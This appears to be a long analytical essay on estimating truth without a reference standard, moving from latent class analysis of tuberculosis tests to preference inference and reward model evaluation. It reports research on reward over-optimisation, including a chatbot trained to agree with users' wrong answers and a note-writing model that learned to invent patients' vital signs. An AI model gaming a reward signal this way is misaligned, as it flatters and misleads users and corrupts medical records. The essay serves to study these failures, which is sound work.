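The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the share of people in each population who have the disease. In each population, the results fall into four groups, depending on whether each test is positive or negative. The shares in these groups add up to 1, so each population gives three independent shares, and two populations give six.

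Here are invented results for 1,000 people in each population.

| Test A | Test B | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 152 | 436 |
| Positive | Negative | 108 | 144 |
| Negative | Positive | 88 | 84 |
| Negative | Negative | 652 | 336 |

Test A is positive for 26 per cent of population 1 and 58 per cent of population 2, a difference of 0.32. Test B is positive for 24 per cent and 52 per cent, a difference of 0.28. If the tests were unrelated, both would be positive for 0.26 × 0.24 = 0.0624 of population 1. Both are actually positive for 0.152, so the excess agreement is 0.0896. In population 2, the excess agreement is 0.436 − 0.58 × 0.52 = 0.1344.

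Hui and Walter assume that this excess exists only because both tests respond to the disease. Let d₁ and d₂ be the shares of people who are ill in the two populations. Let a be how much more often test A is positive in ill people than in healthy ones, and let b be the same for test B. Then

excess agreement in a population = d(1 − d)ab

rise for test A = (d₂ − d₁)a, rise for test B = (d₂ − d₁)b

Dividing the excess by the product of the two rises removes a and b:

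population 1: d₁(1 − d₁) / (d₂ − d₁)² = 0.0896 / (0.32 × 0.28) = 1

population 2: d₂(1 − d₂) / (d₂ − d₁)² = 0.1344 / (0.32 × 0.28) = 1.5

Both equations hold if d₁ is 0.2 and d₂ is 0.6, so a is 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8 and b is 0.7. Test A is therefore positive for 90 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy ones, and test B is positive for 80 per cent of ill people and 10 per cent of healthy ones. Test B misses 20 per cent of cases, but a researcher who had treated test A as correct would have concluded from population 1 that test B misses 108 of 260, or 42 per cent.

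But the equations hold equally well if d₁ is 0.8 and d₂ is 0.4, in which case both tests work backwards and are positive mostly for healthy people. Hui and Walter exclude this solution by assuming that the older test's two error rates add up to less than 1, which they consider reasonable for any test of practical value. So even when the method works, someone has to specify whether a positive result points to disease or to health.

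Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They had results for 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 per cent.

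To check these estimates, they used 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proven by culturing the bacteria. The Mantoux test missed 3.0 per cent of them and the Tine test 3.3 per cent. These rates agree well with the estimates, but the patients came from the same sanatorium study and so probably overlapped with the second group. Because all the patients had the disease, the check provides no evidence about false positives. It was also possible only because tuberculosis does have a reference standard, bacterial culture.

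### What the method assumes

Statisticians call this approach latent class analysis because it sorts cases into hidden groups using observed results. It assumes, first, that the groups exist. For example, a person either has tuberculosis or does not, even if nobody tests them.

It also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. This would be false if sanatorium patients with advanced disease reacted more strongly to a skin test than schoolchildren with an early infection.

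The remaining assumption is that the tests make their errors independently. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that this means that if we know whether an animal is infected, one test's result should not change what we expect from the other. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own two tests were both skin tests, and a patient with a weak immune response might fail to react to either.

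The counts can't confirm any of this, because the method uses all six frequencies to estimate the six unknowns. Researchers have to judge from how the tests work whether their errors are independent. In *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of infected sheep and goats, two of the four tests measured the same biological process, so the researchers added terms to their model to allow for shared errors.

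### When one influence reaches both measures

A user's choices and ratings also depend on the same process, because both reflect what the user believes about an answer. Suppose developers collect 1,000 answers from an older chatbot and 1,000 from a newer one. Test A is whether the user follows the advice, test B is whether the user rates the answer highly, and the counts are the same as before. The hidden state is now whether the answer was good for the user. Latent class analysis would estimate that 20 per cent of the older chatbot's answers and 60 per cent of the newer one's were good, and that users follow only 10 per cent of bad answers.

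Now suppose that only 40 of the older chatbot's answers and 520 of the newer one's were good. One in six of the bad answers was persuasive, which makes 160 from the older chatbot and 80 from the newer one. Users follow both good answers and persuasive bad ones 90 per cent of the time, and rate both highly 80 per cent of the time. The older chatbot then has 40 + 160 = 200 answers that appeal to users, and the newer one has 520 + 80 = 600. These match the numbers of ill people in the medical example, so all eight counts are the same as in that example.

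| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, older chatbot | 20% | 4% |
| Good answers, newer chatbot | 60% | 52% |
| Bad answers that users follow | 10% | 23% |
| Bad answers that users rate highly | 10% | 22% |
| Good answers among those that users both follow and rate highly, older chatbot | 95% | 19% |

Only the independence assumption is false here. Users both follow and like 12.8 per cent of bad answers, but if the errors were independent, they would do so for only 5.1 per cent. The method attributes the extra agreement to good answers, so it overestimates the accuracy of both measures.

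Collecting more answers or adding another population would not reveal the mistake. Another population does provide more frequencies than unknowns. For example, *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* describes a study of two coronavirus tests in three groups of people, which gives nine frequencies for seven unknowns if errors are independent. The extra frequencies can show that a test's accuracy varies between groups. But if users still couldn't tell good answers from persuasive bad ones, a third chatbot's answers would fit the mistaken estimates exactly, whatever its mixture of good, persuasive and other bad answers.

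Adding a better measure might not be enough either. Suppose developers hire a fact-checker who approves 90 per cent of good answers and 10 per cent of bad ones, persuasive or not. With three measures, one set of answers supplies seven frequencies for seven unknowns. From the older chatbot's answers, the method would estimate that the fact-checker recognises only

(0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 160) / 200 = 26 per cent

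of good answers. Users' choices and ratings agree so closely that the method still treats the 200 appealing answers as the good ones, and the fact-checker rightly rejects most of them. For the newer chatbot the figure would be 79 per cent. The difference between 26 and 79 would warn developers that something was wrong, but not which measure was to blame. To trust the fact-checker over the users, they would need some other reason to think that persuasion did not affect the fact-checker.

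Medical statisticians disagree about how much shared errors matter. Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*, accept that errors in the same direction make a test agree more with an imperfect standard, but question whether this must exaggerate the test's accuracy. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring shared errors generally caused little bias, even when an outside factor had a moderate effect on both tests. It also explains that dependence is greatest when a factor that is either present or absent has a very strong effect on both tests. Persuasion in the chatbot example is this kind of factor. Training a system on choices and ratings also selects for answers that do well on both, so developers have more reason than doctors to expect a strong shared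 influence.

Using many raters helps if they have different biases. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that each rater responds to some of an answer's hidden features. They prove that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can recover the features that all raters share. If one rater rewards accuracy and length while another rewards accuracy and flattery, they share only accuracy. But if every rater also rewards confidence, that feature "would be indistinguishable from a true causal one", meaning one that people have good reason to value.

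The proof also requires every rater to respond to every feature that matters. If only blind raters noticed that an answer was unusable with a screen reader, the method would discard their objection along with the biases. Ng and colleagues have a separate result that does not depend on disagreement among raters. It applies when developers can name and measure the suspect feature, such as length, so someone must first suspect the right feature.

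### Fitting behaviour with any values at all

Researchers who use latent class analysis can assume that a test makes mistakes at a fixed rate, but people's mistakes vary with the situation. An observer who has only people's behaviour must work out both what they value and how well they pursue it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. If π is what the person would do in every situation, then

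p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows π perfectly, so watching the person for longer can't help. The observer still has to find the right planner p and reward R. In the earlier example, a driver takes a longer road that avoids a school. Each row below describes a planner and reward that could produce everything this driver does.

| What the driver values | How the driver decides |
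|---|---|
| Children's safety | Chooses well |
| Saving time | Misjudges which road is faster |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits |
| Acting exactly as the driver in fact acts | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Not acting as the driver in fact acts | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Harm to children | Does the opposite of what would achieve it |

Armstrong and Mindermann call three of these pairs degenerate: the driver who values nothing, the one who values acting as they act, and the one who values not doing so. Each simply copies the record of the driver's behaviour into the planner or the reward. They fit perfectly and explain nothing. The driver who wants to harm children comes from reversing both parts of the first pair. If −p is a planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite, then

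−p(−R) = p(R)

and the two drivers behave identically. In fact, any reward whatever will fit, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but those are less serious. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. Two rewards that lead a rational person to act the same way in one environment may lead to different actions in another, so an observer can often distinguish them by varying the environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences. Both groups generally assume that people choose rationally given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises when the observer does not know how rational the person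 is.

An AI system that inferred a person's values from behaviour alone could make very serious mistakes. Suppose it must choose between two actions, one worth 1 to the person and the other worth −1, and doesn't know which is which. Choosing either one risks a loss of 2 compared with the better action. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, half the worst case, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever the system does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

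### Why the simplest explanation may not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This preference is called Occam's razor. One way to make it precise is to measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the driver's behaviour is a million bits long. No pair of planner and reward can be much shorter, because applying the planner to the reward reproduces the behaviour. A pair in which the driver values nothing needs only that program and an instruction to ignore the reward, which might take 100 bits, so it is almost as short as any pair can be. A pair in which the driver wants to harm children is about as short as one in which the driver wants to protect them, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus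 signs.

Even a couple of minus signs could make the reversed pair less probable initially, but that depends on the programming language used to describe the pairs. Under a common rule, each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so if the reversal took 10 bits, the odds against the reversed pair would be about 1,000 to 1. Another language might make the reversed pair the shorter one. In most of science, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because rival theories make different predictions and the data eventually outweigh the initial odds. Here both drivers behave identically in every situation, so no observation of their behaviour would change the odds.

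Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair most people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

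A reference standard for values would also have to specify which actions count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. One study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side. The division into values and mistakes therefore depends partly on who makes it.

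Armstrong and Mindermann call this last step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of their case. An account of human biases can be very complicated and still be part of the shortest explanation. If the brain does combine goals with error-prone planning, the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour may contain something close to the reasonable pair. Each degenerate pair would then be slightly longer, because it would contain that program plus an extra instruction. But the reversed pair would still be about as simple as the right one. And if the brain had a dozen interacting parts, somebody would still need to decide which were values and which were sources of error.

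### What observers can add

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others have made a mistake, and these judgements often agree. If behaviour alone can't support them, people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* adds that we attribute preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict what people will do.

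Developers can state such an assumption outright. Suppose a woman chooses cake over fruit on 8 evenings out of 10. If her choices are noisy but unbiased, the formula used for reward models gives

score for cake − score for fruit = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.4

Now suppose that on 7 evenings out of 10 she acts on impulse and always takes the cake. She then chooses deliberately on the other 3 evenings, and takes the cake on only 1 of them:

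score for cake − score for fruit = ln(1 / 2) = −0.7

Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the conclusion reverses once the assumed rate of impulsive choices exceeds 60 per cent. Developers could look for evidence about the right rate, such as what she orders when she has to decide a day ahead. But they would be assuming that her earlier choice has more authority than her later one, and that premise was also disputed for the self-binding directives.

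Simple assumptions can work well where people have plenty of practice. Rawat and Rust describe a project at Google that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. People travel often and soon learn if a road is slow. They choose a career or a treatment for a serious illness far less often, so they have fewer chances to correct their mistakes.

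A known bias can even help an observer infer what someone prefers. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), someone has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so an observer learns nothing about which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one, which shows their preference only if the observer already knows they are over-optimistic.

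Developers could also try to learn people's biases from data, an approach that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) examines. They could give people tasks with known rewards, such as a maze that pays $10 for reaching the exit, learn what mistakes people make, and allow for the same mistakes when the reward is unknown. This resembles checking the tuberculosis tests on patients whose disease had been proven by culture. It works if people make the same mistakes in both kinds of task, but developers can't check that where the reward is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann describe early work that instead starts with a roughly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. They call this promising, but the starting point is still an assumption about how people think.

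One could also look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is betting as if he has that pair. Alice stays in the game. She may want to win his money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence.

This one decision fits both motives, even though they are exact opposites. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Brain research might one day give similar evidence about people, but we would still have to know what each brain signal represented. Asking Alice is easier, but what she says is also part of her behaviour, and an observer who believes her assumes that she is honest and understands her own motives.

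Knowing someone's values and biases would not by itself make an AI system safe. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that knew what an irrational person valued could often satisfy those values better by taking control of the person's decisions. Their framework can represent the difference between an advertisement that informs a buyer and one that overrides the buyer's judgement, but the purchase alone is consistent with both.

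### Testing a person instead of watching

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a system could detect some biases by deliberately changing what happens to people. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success. The user tends to choose whichever option seems best so far, but may misperceive the results. The observer sees only the user's choices.

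Suppose a diner has two restaurants nearby. One serves a good meal 40 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, but the diner mistakes half of all bad meals for good ones. The meals then seem good

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 per cent of the time at the first restaurant

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 60 per cent of the time at the second

Biechy and colleagues prove that we cannot tell such a biased diner from an accurate one whose local restaurants really are good 70 and 60 per cent of the time, however long we watch where they eat. If the two diners start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule, they make each sequence of choices with the same probability.

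A second diner has confirmation bias, so the more highly they think of a restaurant, the more often they mistake its bad meals for good ones. Biechy and colleagues show that this diner may get stuck with the worse restaurant forever. But if a diner already trusts a restaurant enough, an observer can identify this bias by arranging a run of bad meals there, because an accurate diner will eventually leave while a biased one will keep coming back. The observer can make the chance of error as small as they like by making the run long enough.

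The test can fail to detect other biases. A diner who mistakes some good meals for bad ones, but never the reverse, will judge a run of bad meals just as an accurate diner would. There is also an obvious objection to giving people bad results on purpose, even in Biechy and colleagues' milder version, which leaves users free to choose.

This result does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how a person would react to every possible run of bad meals. The restaurant test works because the observer considers only two kinds of diner, which is an assumption about the planner. The test also assumes that each meal really is good or bad. An observer could use it to learn whether someone misperceives the results of a chatbot's advice, but not which results they should want.

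### Whether there is anything to estimate

The methods described so far all assume that people have values to infer, even if those values are hard to observe. In an experiment published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence against a simple version of this assumption. They offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If they had simply been reporting a preference they already had, they should have ranked the bets the same way both times.

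Slovic, Lichtenstein and others came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it. Kanwal and Tran review this research, which includes effects of wording and question order like those Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers. People's answers also depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options. Some researchers model these effects with mathematics from quantum physics, in which measuring one thing can change the result of measuring another. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people what they prefer is itself an intervention.

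This is a more serious problem than shared error. When two tests miss a case of tuberculosis, the patient still has the disease, but if choosing and pricing each create a preference, there was no earlier preference for either answer to misreport. Latent class analysis might still produce precise error rates from such answers, because it fits whatever two groups would explain the agreement between them. In the chatbot example, it found a group of appealing answers, and nothing in the calculation showed that these were not the good ones.

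Someone whose preference forms only when a rating form appears on the screen has no earlier standard to recover, unlike the woman who came to love the city, whose earlier standard we could at least describe.

But these experiments do not show that people construct all their preferences. Researchers often study close or unfamiliar choices because a change of wording is most likely to matter there. In the experiment with social security numbers, the digits affected how much people offered, so the amounts were partly arbitrary, but almost everyone still offered more for the better of two wines. Kanwal and Tran report a similar pattern in other research, where choosing something made people like it more mainly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain.

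Some evidence also supports the existence of more lasting values. Kanwal and Tran cite research finding that people in many cultures organise their values around a few shared dimensions, such as security, achievement and benevolence. Other studies found that such values persist over time and influence economic and social choices. Kanwal and Tran had little reason to exaggerate this evidence, because they support the view that preferences are constructed.

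But the values that persist are broad, and even they can change between generations and as people age. They also leave many decisions open. Ines could care about achievement and benevolence all her life and still not know whether to take the job overseas.

Suppose a reward model scores one answer 0.1 higher than another, meaning that people prefer it about 52.5 per cent of the time. This could be because everyone slightly prefers it, because two groups have strong and opposite preferences, or because people had no preference until they were asked. Developers could ask the same people to compare the answers again on different days, changing the wording of the question and the order of the answers. If each person's preference kept reversing with the wording or the order, the difference in score would not reflect a preference they already had. If each person's preference stayed the same, developers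 would have better evidence that it was real, though an answer could also win every time because it was persuasive.

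## Reward models checked against human votes

Developers usually check a reward model by setting aside some human comparisons and counting how often the model prefers the answer that people preferred. They report the percentage as the model's accuracy. This check is quick, while training a chatbot against the reward model and asking people whether they like the result is slow and very expensive. So it matters whether accuracy, or any other quick measure, predicts how the trained chatbot will do. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by running the full process of training and human evaluation nine times.

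### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The paper uses 12 quick measures. Seven compare a reward model with 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. One of these measures is accuracy, three compare the reward model's overall assessment of 20 chatbots with the voters', and three concern its confidence. The other five measure how well the reward model tells right answers from wrong ones, using 32 chatbot answers to each question. These questions have checkable answers and cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. These five subjects and seven categories of voters' questions make up 12 domains.

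For the full test, the researchers trained nine copies of the same chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the chatbot to favour the top-scoring answer over another of the 16. Nothing else differed between the runs, so any difference in the results beyond chance must come from the reward model. The researchers then put the nine trained chatbots and three unaltered ones on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes.

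| Reward model used in training | Arena score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206 to 1226 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194 to 1212 |
| None (the original chatbot) | 1178 | 1168 to 1187 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163 to 1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163 to 1180 |

The best reward model raised the chatbot's score by 38 points, which on this scale means the new version beats the original in about 55 per cent of votes. Four of the nine reward models lowered the score slightly, though within the margin of error. The number in each name gives the reward model's size in billions of parameters. Size did not reliably predict the result, and the largest model came last.

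Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores. Two measures of whether a reward model ranked whole chatbots in the right order barely correlated with the scores, perhaps because a reward model can get the averages right and still misjudge many individual pairs. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the scores better than its average performance did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Among these leading reward models, a higher score on RewardBench, the only earlier benchmark for such models, went with a less popular chatbot.

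The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results. With only nine reward models, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.95 for the true figure. They also examined 74 combinations of measure and domain (7 × 7 for the votes and 5 × 5 for the checkable questions), and the best of 74 will look better than it is. They acknowledge that the results apply to one starting chatbot and one training method.

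### Votes in the outcome column

This is close to how medicine compares trials, with each reward model's quick measure as the surrogate and its Arena score as the outcome. Most evaluations of reward models don't include an outcome measure.

But the outcomes in this study are votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, who read two answers and choose one, usually before acting on either. The votes therefore have the same weakness as the immediate ratings in the shopping experiment. Frick and colleagues call them "ground truth", which is accurate for a company that wants visitors to prefer its chatbot. But votes are only a surrogate for whether the chatbot is good for people, so on that question the study validates one surrogate against another.

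The two columns also come from the same website. If its visitors overvalue confident, neatly formatted answers, a reward model with the same weakness will score higher on accuracy and train a chatbot that wins more votes. The results show a small sign of such a shared error. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, measures based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while measures based on checkable answers predicted them as well as before.

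Votes still have advantages over the alternatives. Thousands of people cast them about their own questions, in over 121 languages, and nobody told them what to value. Frick and colleagues deliberately avoided using another language model as the judge, since it would have added its own biases to the voters'. Much of the other research on reward models does use one, because it can score millions of answers.

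### Over-optimisation against an artificial standard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens as training against a reward model continues. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They had the gold model label pairs of answers and fitted other reward models, the proxies, to those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the scores that both the proxy and the gold model gave it. Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising.

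For reinforcement learning, they found that a simple formula described the gold score:

gain = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far training has moved the language model's answers from where they began, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gain is 1.0 when d is 1 and peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5. It then falls to 0.1 when d is 12 and to −1.2 when d is 15, where the language model is worse than before training. A developer who tested it only at d = 1 would find a real improvement and might expect further improvement from more training.

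In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on human comparisons without a separate reward model, and fitted the same formula to them. Their gold standard was the language model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their simplified model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

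√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence that developers allow and M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings no more benefit and risks harm. More data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, and so raises the possible gain by only about 22 per cent. The formula fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard.

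In those experiments, however, the gold model supplied both the comparisons and the final scores. The proxies could therefore be wrong only because they had too little data, had randomly noisy data, or were too small to learn from it. Human raters can also be wrong in a consistent direction. If they reward flattery, more comparisons will teach a reward model to reward flattery more reliably. So log M is at best an upper limit on safe optimisation when the labels come from people.

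A reward model's accuracy is an incomplete guide to the quality of the resulting chatbot, even when the same artificial standard is used to measure both. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then used each in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which served as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the quality of the resulting chatbot was 0.75 when the chatbot picked the best of several drafts, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce chatbots of quite different quality.

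In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge short stories, some by giving a verdict directly and others by reasoning in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the direct judges produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run, the writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a writer whose judge had not been trained for the task.

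As the standard for these ratings, the researchers used a model they had trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as better. Its choices matched Reddit's votes on 79 per cent of new pairs. They used it first to label the stories for training the judges, and later to rate the writers trained with those judges. This model was itself a direct judge, from the same family of models as the others, so the direct judges may have won partly because they shared more of its errors. Raychev and colleagues present their ranking as conditional on this standard, and a limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

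All these experiments need a gold standard that researchers can consult as often as they like, so the researchers treat one model's scores as correct. This is a good way to study how over-optimisation happens. But a developer can't use it to find where the true score peaks for a real reward model, because that requires the human judgments that the gold model replaces.

### Comparing and inspecting reward functions

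*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes EPIC, a distance for comparing reward functions directly, because watching a trained system is not enough to show whether it learned the right one. In the paper's example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the system will choose A and appear to have learned correctly. If A disappears, it will choose C, which the user likes least.

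EPIC first removes differences that never affect the best course of action, such as a bonus for approaching a goal that the system pays back later. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. If we skip the first step and score the user's A, B and C as 2, 1 and 0, and the system's as 2, 0 and 1, then ρ and the distance are both 0.5. The difference can therefore be measured before A disappears. Gleave and colleagues proved that when the learned reward is a small distance from the true one, there is a limit to how much a system can lose by pursuing it, provided that the chosen situations cover those the system will meet.

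That condition is demanding. One test used a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal did. When the situations for comparison came from random movement, which rarely reached that spot, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward. A reward learned from preferences looked worse, at 0.069. But a system trained on the learned reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward (−5.6 against −5.2), while a system trained on Mirage scored −30.4. Mirage's distance rose to 0.397 only when the comparison used a broader mixture of situations. An AI system that trains against a reward model will tend to find such spots, because the score is highest there.

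EPIC also needs a true reward to compare against, and Gleave and colleagues accept that one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest that developers without one could see which learned rewards cluster together, since methods that agree are more likely to be right. This check fails if the methods share an error, as choices and ratings did in the two-test example.

Researchers can inspect a learned reward without having the true one. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, studied a simple game in which an agent had to reach a coloured block. The correct reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. They checked which parts of the image affected the learned reward and guessed that it was actually 1 whenever no block was visible. They confirmed this by editing the image. When they deleted the block, the reward was close to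 1 although the agent had reached nothing, and when they added a second block, it stayed near 0 even when the agent reached one.

In ordinary play the two rules gave the same results, because the block vanished from view when the agent covered it. An agent trained on the wrong rule also did well in a new version with two blocks, but that agent would have failed in a game with an object that destroyed the blocks. Similarly, in the Atari game Seaquest, the learned reward relied mainly on the score displayed on the screen.

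This kind of inspection suits reward models that score advice. A developer can add a compliment to an answer, leave the advice unchanged, and see whether the score rises. But someone has to know that compliments shouldn't affect the score. Michaud and colleagues could recognise the wrong rule because they had the game's code, and no equivalent code exists for whether someone should take a job overseas.

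### When developers can buy the outcome

Two papers from October 2026 give surrogates a more modest role. In Lee and Kosorok (2026), *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, a system repeatedly chooses an action and observes a surrogate each time. It can then choose to observe the real outcome as well, but only a limited number of times. It uses the surrogate to predict the outcome and to decide when to observe it.

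Their correction for a bad surrogate is simple. Suppose the surrogate predicts an outcome of 0.7 but the true average is 0.5, and the system pays to see the outcome on one occasion in ten. On the other nine it records the prediction. On the tenth it adds the error, multiplied by ten to make up for the occasions it skipped:

average recorded value = 0.7 + 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.7) / 0.1 = 0.5

The answer is right even though the surrogate was wrong. If the system buys no outcomes, the second term disappears and the average stays at 0.7. Buying fewer outcomes also slows learning. Apart from smaller factors, the guaranteed limit on losses is proportional to 1 + √(T/B), where T is the number of actions and B is the number of outcomes bought. This expression equals 2 if the system buys every outcome and 11 if it buys one in a hundred.

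Lee and Kosorok tested the method on data from a video app. The surrogate was whether someone watched for more than seven seconds, and the outcome was the share of the video they watched. This was a fair test of the method, but the share watched would itself be a surrogate in a study of whether the videos were good for the viewer.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who can get expert labels for only a few answers and must choose which ones. Typical answers are a poor choice, because the surrogate may be accurate on those and badly wrong on a rare kind that training will make common. In one test, a chatbot agreed with a user's mistaken answer to a trivia question 3.1 per cent of the time. The surrogate rewarded agreement, and optimising against it raised that rate to 37.7 per cent. After the researchers corrected the surrogate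 with 256 labels on typical answers, the rate was still above 33 per cent. When they instead used a method that favours answers optimisation could make common to choose the 256, the rate fell to 2.1 per cent.

They also trained a model to write notes from doctors' conversations with patients. The surrogate rewarded complete notes, so the model learned to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. The share of final notes with three or more invented readings was 19.8 per cent when the eight notes labelled were typical ones, and 1.0 per cent when the method chose which eight to label. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the reference ratings because physicians were not available to review thousands of notes.

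Any developer could use this lesson about where to look, but both papers assume that someone can be paid to supply the true outcome. A trivia question has a correct answer, and a reviewer can check a note against the conversation. The theory in Dandapanthula and colleagues also assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the surrogate, which they say typically cannot be verified. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026), a medical statistics paper, shows how to build a surrogate before a trial begins, but its method also requires the true outcome, in records of earlier patients.

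### Construct validity

Psychologists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety and intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, 1955) explains how to justify such measures when there is no criterion, the psychologists' counterpart of a reference standard. The researcher starts from a theory of how the quantity relates to other things, uses it to predict people's scores, and tests those predictions. For example, churchgoers should score higher than non-churchgoers on a questionnaire that measures favorable attitudes to the church. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the quantity, the theory may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed.

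Testing several predictions that follow from a claim suits inferred rewards better than surrogate endpoint validation does, because it doesn't require a final endpoint. Suppose developers claim that a reward model scores the quality of advice about debt. The score should then fall when a false interest rate is inserted into an answer, and stay the same when a compliment is added. Answers that experienced debt advisers prefer should score higher. People who receive high-scoring advice should miss fewer payments than people who receive low-scoring advice. No single result would establish the claim, but together the results could make it more or less credible.

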